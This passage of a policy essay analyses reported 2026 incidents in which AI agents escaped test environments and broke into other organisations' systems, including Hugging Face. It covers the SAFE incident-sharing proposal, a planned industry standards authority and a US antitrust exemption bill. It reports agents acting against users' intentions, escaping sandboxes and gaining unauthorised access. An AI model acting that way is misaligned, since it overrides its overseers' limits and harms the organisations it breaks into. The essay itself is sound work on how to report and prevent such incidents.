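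An earlier announcement might have helped the other developers more. If OpenAI had published its May findings on 26 May and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its April break-in by 29 May and told Irregular by 1 June, eight weeks sooner than it did. That would have been too late to prevent Google's incidents in May. It could have prevented Anthropic's later cases, Meta's case and OpenAI's own case with Irregular, but only if they happened after the beginning of June, and their dates are unclear.

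This calculation assumes that Anthropic would have treated the May findings as seriously as the attack on Hugging Face, which is doubtful. Anthropic had already received a more general warning in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which was published in May and came from a pilot assessment in which all four developers took part. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments. Yet Anthropic's April break-in stayed hidden until a rival announced one serious attack with a named victim. In the study by Madsen and colleagues, airlines similarly learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

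Google's incidents are the most plausible example of breaches that better reporting could have prevented. Anthropic did not notice its April break-in at the time. If it had noticed and told Irregular, the contractor could have corrected its set-up before it tested Google's model in May. That would have required only one report from a customer to a supplier, rather than a collaborative.

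## Proposals to pool AI incidents, and the antitrust question

In August 2026 an alliance of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a permanent channel for the kind of warning that Anthropic could have sent Irregular in April. Members would report their agents' incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for failures that recur across organisations and recommend ways to prevent them. SAFE would be closer to a collaborative than anything the AI industry is known to have built, but the proposal is only a draft, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when it published the draft. Developers also worry about US antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

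### What members would report

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July, six days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the SAFE draft followed on 4 August, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), by the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that published the draft, lists Hugging Face, the victim of that attack, among the companies that wrote it, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat.

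Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that members would have to tell SAFE when an AI system does any of the following:

- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an incident even if their model had treated the environment as a simulation. That rule would cover most of the 2026 breaches. Unauthorised access would count whether or not it did any harm, which would remove Google's argument for staying silent.

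*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out seven choices that designers of any such system must make. The table applies them to SAFE.

| Design choice | SAFE's draft |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, not blame or enforcement |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, researchers and infrastructure operators report to SAFE |
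| Type of incident | Security failures involving AI agents |
| How far the harm has gone | Incidents and some near misses |
| Enforcement | Members agree to report |
| Anonymity | Reports to SAFE are confidential, but members later publish their own accounts |
| What happens afterwards | Joint analysis, shared recommendations and an update on repairs |

SAFE would include far more kinds of organisation than a pool of frontier developers would, so it could avoid a gap like the one the Army's absence left in the airlines' pool.

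SAFE covers a narrower range of incidents because it is a proposal for pooling security incidents. Cases where an agent deleted a customer's live database that it had permission to use, or a chatbot recommended a dangerous drug dose, would not clearly fit any of the three categories. A good result from SAFE would therefore leave other kinds of harm uncounted.

### The deadlines, applied to the 2026 breaches

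Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report these time limits:

| Time limit | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

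If the clock started when a developer discovered its own role, OpenAI would easily have met the limits for reporting and publication, since it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack after one day. Anthropic published its three cases on the fourth business day after finding the first. Google would have had to publish by about the end of August, nearly three weeks before the Wall Street Journal revealed Google's cases.

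Even that gain isn't certain, because members may delay publication for security, legal or investigative reasons. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a critique from a pilot's point of view, argues for a stricter default in which reports stay confidential but the lessons become public. Under this default, the organisation involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers but could not decide alone whether publication was safe, a safeguard that Google's silence shows is needed.

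Reporting near misses could matter more than disclosing breaches faster. OpenAI's staff learned around 26 May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A confidential report filed within four business days would have reached SAFE by 1 June, almost six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Whether OpenAI would have had to file one depends on which near misses the final rules cover.

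Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. He told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that nobody publishes cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through. He also said that existing systems for reporting software flaws don't suit agents, because an agent's bad behaviour may have no patch and may not recur in the same form. Both points are convincing, although research on airlines suggests that companies overlook near misses unless the danger is obvious.

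All the deadlines in the table apply to the member, but SAFE's value as a warning system would also depend on how quickly its own analysts worked. PSA Airlines waited three to six months for new data to appear in the aviation pool. At that speed, a report from 1 June would have reached other developers in September at the earliest.

### What SAFE would do with the reports

SAFE's reviews would cover everything involved in a failure, including the model, its safeguards and tools, the software it ran on, the monitoring, the people in charge and the suppliers. In the 2026 breaches, developers and their contractor had misunderstood each other about the test set-up, and a review of the models alone could have missed that.

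The Linux Foundation says SAFE could then publish reusable tests, rules for detecting an attack, and recommended settings. The tests would be particularly helpful to rivals. If one developer's agent escapes through a flaw, SAFE could turn the case into a test that every member runs on its own systems. Members would learn whether they had the same weakness without seeing how the first developer trained its model.

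Members would still decide for themselves whether to adopt a recommendation. The 90-day update would show whether the company that had the incident fixed the problem, but no similar update would show whether the other members had acted. In Michigan, by contrast, the surgeons' coordinating centre counted infections again after every change.

SAFE would also struggle to tell whether agents were becoming safer. Neither the Linux Foundation nor Axios describes a plan to collect the number of tasks that members' agents perform. Without this information, SAFE could still find common causes of incidents, but it could not calculate incident rates.

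### Confidential reports without legal protection

SAFE's organisers cite NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as their model. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the AI equivalent of a flight recorder is the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can record everything the model does. Members would have to keep prompts, records of an agent's actions, and the permissions and login details it used.

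The comparison with aviation mixes NASA's system, which relies on people choosing to admit mistakes, with airlines' separate analysis of recorder data. SAFE is more like the recorder analysis, because an agent's records exist whether or not an employee is willing to speak up. But a company still has to search those records and report on itself, and it needs some assurance about what will happen after it does.

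The FAA may not use pilots' reports to NASA to punish them, but SAFE offers no safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, an unsigned commentary, quotes the SAFE draft as preserving the legal rights of regulators and affected parties. It argues that a victim's lawyer could demand in court the records that a member keeps for SAFE.

Florida's attorney general cited the Hugging Face incident when he asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). A developer that knows of that case could reasonably hesitate to describe its next failure frankly.

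Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there was "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. He may be right about security companies, which already exchange information about attackers, but a developer takes a greater legal risk when it reports that its own agent attacked someone else. It is also too early to judge how willing companies are, since agreeing with a draft doesn't commit them to sharing anything.

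Evidence from hospitals is mixed: those in Ohio thought legal protection was essential, while those in Illinois managed without the federal scheme. SAFE's members would have less to hide in one respect, because they must tell the victim about an incident immediately. Legal privilege would mainly protect a company's analysis of why the incident happened, which is also what other developers most need.

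### Who has joined

InfoCom lists Amazon and Microsoft among the alliance's participants, so at least two members of the Frontier Model Forum take part. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describes software from both companies, including Amazon's language for setting limits on what an agent may do. Mistral has contributed a model that classifies unsafe content. Contributing software is much easier than reporting an incident, and joining the alliance doesn't yet commit anyone to SAFE's rules.

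OpenAI and Anthropic are absent from SAFE, which is a serious weakness because they disclosed most of the known breaches. They could also free-ride on any recommendations SAFE publishes. Restricting the recommendations to members would give outsiders a reason to join, but it would leave non-members exposed to failures that SAFE already understood. SAFE could compromise by publishing the recommendations and sharing the detailed cases, with names removed, only with contributors.

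SAFE appears to have moved slowly since the summer. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented it as a request for comments. The alliance was still growing in October, when the software company GitLab announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it had joined. GitLab wrote about sharing tools and practices, not about reporting incidents.

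### A standards authority planned by three developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly working on a separate body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that they hope to launch by early 2027. It is expected to set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, and Stan's outlet had not verified it. The authority had not launched when these reports appeared in late September.

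A common reporting standard would fill a gap, and the three companies are large enough for others to follow their definition. But someone would still have to receive the reports, compare cases and agree on changes. The authority's definition could also differ from SAFE's, and a company that belonged to both would then have to classify every incident twice.

The companies based their plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison leaves out FINRA's main source of power: federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, a government agency oversees it, and it can fine or expel members. The three developers also wanted federal oversight at first, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The authority's own enforcement powers remain unclear.

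An authority run by three developers, with no power to penalise any of them, would be much more like the chemical industry's unenforced codes than the nuclear operators' inspections.

Governments may set some reporting rules first. Australia wants companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to ASPI. The government hoped to introduce legislation before the end of 2026. OpenAI has apologised for unauthorised access in Australia and for notifying the authorities late. It has promised a task force to recommend better incident reporting.

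### Why antitrust law worries developers

A government that orders a company to report to its own agency creates no antitrust problem, because the company isn't making an agreement with a rival. SAFE and the Frontier Model Forum do involve agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge such agreements in two ways:

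- Some are illegal *per se*, which means that a court condemns them without weighing their benefits. Price-fixing is the standard example.
- Most others fall under the *rule of reason*, which means that a court compares the benefits to competition with the harm.

An exchange of incident reports would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it limits output, which is a classic antitrust violation. Felstead therefore lists incident sharing and agreed pauses as separate kinds of cooperation.

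In 2000, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for cooperation that was unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy and did not reflect later changes in the law. Andrew Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

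The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that several respondents, including the research organisation RAND, urged the agencies to address AI security. Guidance would be quicker than a new law, but it would only describe how federal agencies intended to act, so customers and competitors could still sue.

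Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement in advance, though this often takes months. That delay may be acceptable for setting up a permanent incident pool, but it makes the review useless to a researcher who has found an attack that works on a rival's model today.

### How much antitrust law really prevents

A Just Security article calls antitrust fear a central reason why developers do not cooperate more. Its evidence is mostly the companies' calls for government action and employees' private remarks about their lawyers' advice. The article also recommends a proposed law that its writers helped develop. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalry may limit cooperation too.

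The strongest example concerns distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it and had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony is hard to reconcile with press reports from April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect and block copying. The reports may have overstated the cooperation, or the companies may have arranged some of it without a full discussion among the Forum's members. Either way, Just Security's claim that US companies are not collaborating against distillation at all is too strong.

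Other cooperation has gone ahead under existing law, including the Forum's sharing agreement and the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. Felstead notes that the tests covered only public models, possibly because the companies feared scrutiny of work on unreleased ones. Fear that a rival would copy unreleased models would also explain the choice.

Antitrust law also gives a company that doesn't want to share a convenient excuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI made a similar point in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, saying that legal protection would remove companies' excuse for silence. If antitrust law is the main obstacle, sharing should increase soon after Congress grants that protection. Cybersecurity gives some reason for doubt, since participation in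 the government's automated system fell while the 2015 Act's protections were in force.

### What the proposed exemption covers

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026, follows the approach of the 2015 Act. It would exempt two activities from antitrust law: sharing information or assistance to deal with certain AI risks, and agreeing to delay or limit AI to reduce those risks. The table illustrates each risk.

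| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese laboratory copies an American model for use in weapons |
| AI substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | A jailbreak gets a model to help design a virus |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | An agent shuts down part of a power grid |
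| AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, contain or switch it off | Agents escape a test environment |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates one of the risks above | A model trains a successor that its developer can't control |
| Outsiders could gain unauthorised access that creates one of the risks above or benefits one of the four countries | Thieves copy a model's internal files |

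The list covers failures during training and testing as well as in public use, so developers could probably have relied on it to share the details of the 2026 breaches. It would not cover many everyday incidents, such as an agent deleting one customer's data. The bill would not make sharing those illegal, but ordinary antitrust law would still apply, leaving companies with the uncertainty the bill aims to remove.

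A company that receives shared information may use it only to deal with a covered risk and must have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. This rule resembles the Forum's list of permitted uses, but a company that broke it would face a legal penalty, the loss of its exemption.

The exemption is also a defence that a company raises after it is sued. The company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose. "Exclusively" allows other purposes only if they make up an insubstantial part of the action.

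Sharing the information that an incident pool needs most would pass that test most easily, because a developer gains little commercially from telling rivals how its agent escaped. Sharing evidence of distillation, however, also protects sales, so a plaintiff could argue that money was more than an insubstantial part of the purpose. The sponsors nevertheless promote the bill mainly as a defence against distillation.

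Even with the exemption, a developer would face several other legal risks when it reported an incident.

| What a developer might fear | Would the bill help? |
|---|---|
| A lawsuit claiming that the exchange itself was anticompetitive | Yes, if the developer can prove its purpose |
| A victim's lawyers obtaining the incident report | No |
| A regulator penalising the developer for the incident | No |
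| The public obtaining documents that the developer gave the government | Only for notices of an agreed delay |

The bill therefore would not supply the safe harbour that SAFE lacks.

Bob Latta, one of the bill's sponsors in the House, had filed an earlier version on 18 June as an amendment to a larger House bill (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may consider, so filing the amendment did not add the exemption to that bill. The amendment protected exchanges of information for planning a delay and required notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department. The later bill also protects the agreement to delay, and it requires notice only to the Justice Department.

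### Agreed delays and the risk of entrenchment

There is a reasonable safety case for companies agreeing to delay releases. A recent executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. A company willing to allow 90 days would lose two months of sales to rivals that stopped at 30. If all of them agreed on 90, none would fall behind. But the same agreement would keep better products from customers for two extra months, and the companies could profit from it because they could keep selling their older models without fear of a new competitor.

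In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide to stop competing by itself but would need the other project's consent to assist it, so doing both might count as an unlawful agreement to limit output.

The bill treats delays more strictly than information sharing, though not in every respect. Before starting a delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The government would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers and smaller competitors might not know why a product was late. The bill includes a clause that the exemption for sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or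 boycotts, but it has no such clause for delays. Companies would still have to prove that they had acted only to reduce a covered risk, which should rule out an ordinary cartel.

The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay, even one that companies had agreed to in good faith, if it could show that the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall. It might argue, for example, that a pause by American companies would let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

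Such exemptions could entrench the largest developers. Felstead, who supports legal reform, accepts that AI already shows signs of market concentration. A small company that stays outside an agreement to delay could gain by releasing its product while the leaders waited. It has more to fear from standards that only a large company can afford to meet, or from a closed pool that warns only its members about attacks. The bill would not require any group to admit smaller competitors.

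Just Security argues that the exemption would help smaller developers, which have fewer lawyers and cannot use the Forum's channels. That is true if they find partners willing to share with them. An incident pool could reduce the risk of entrenchment by admitting any developer that reports under the same rules and by publishing its safety lessons. A standards authority that certifies auditors and is run by three market leaders deserves more suspicion, because its decisions could raise their competitors' costs.

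Google has endorsed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the sponsors' list of supporters, but that doesn't mean they oppose it. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards.

Developers could begin pooling incident reports without settling the argument about delays, because each would report what went wrong and then decide alone whether to hold back a model. They would still need to be careful about sharing how many tasks their agents perform, since that number reveals how much business a company has. A trusted third party could collect those figures and give members only incident rates, which would protect the companies' secrets and reduce the antitrust risk.

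The distinction is harder to maintain when members agree on a change. Suppose several developers decided after the July breaches that none of them would run hacking tests until an outsider had confirmed that the test environment had no internet access. They would have to write to the Justice Department first, because the bill requires notice of limits on testing, even though most people would call this one a shared safety practice. A contractor such as Irregular could avoid much of the difficulty by deciding on its own to require that check before every test, because its customers would not have to agree with one another.
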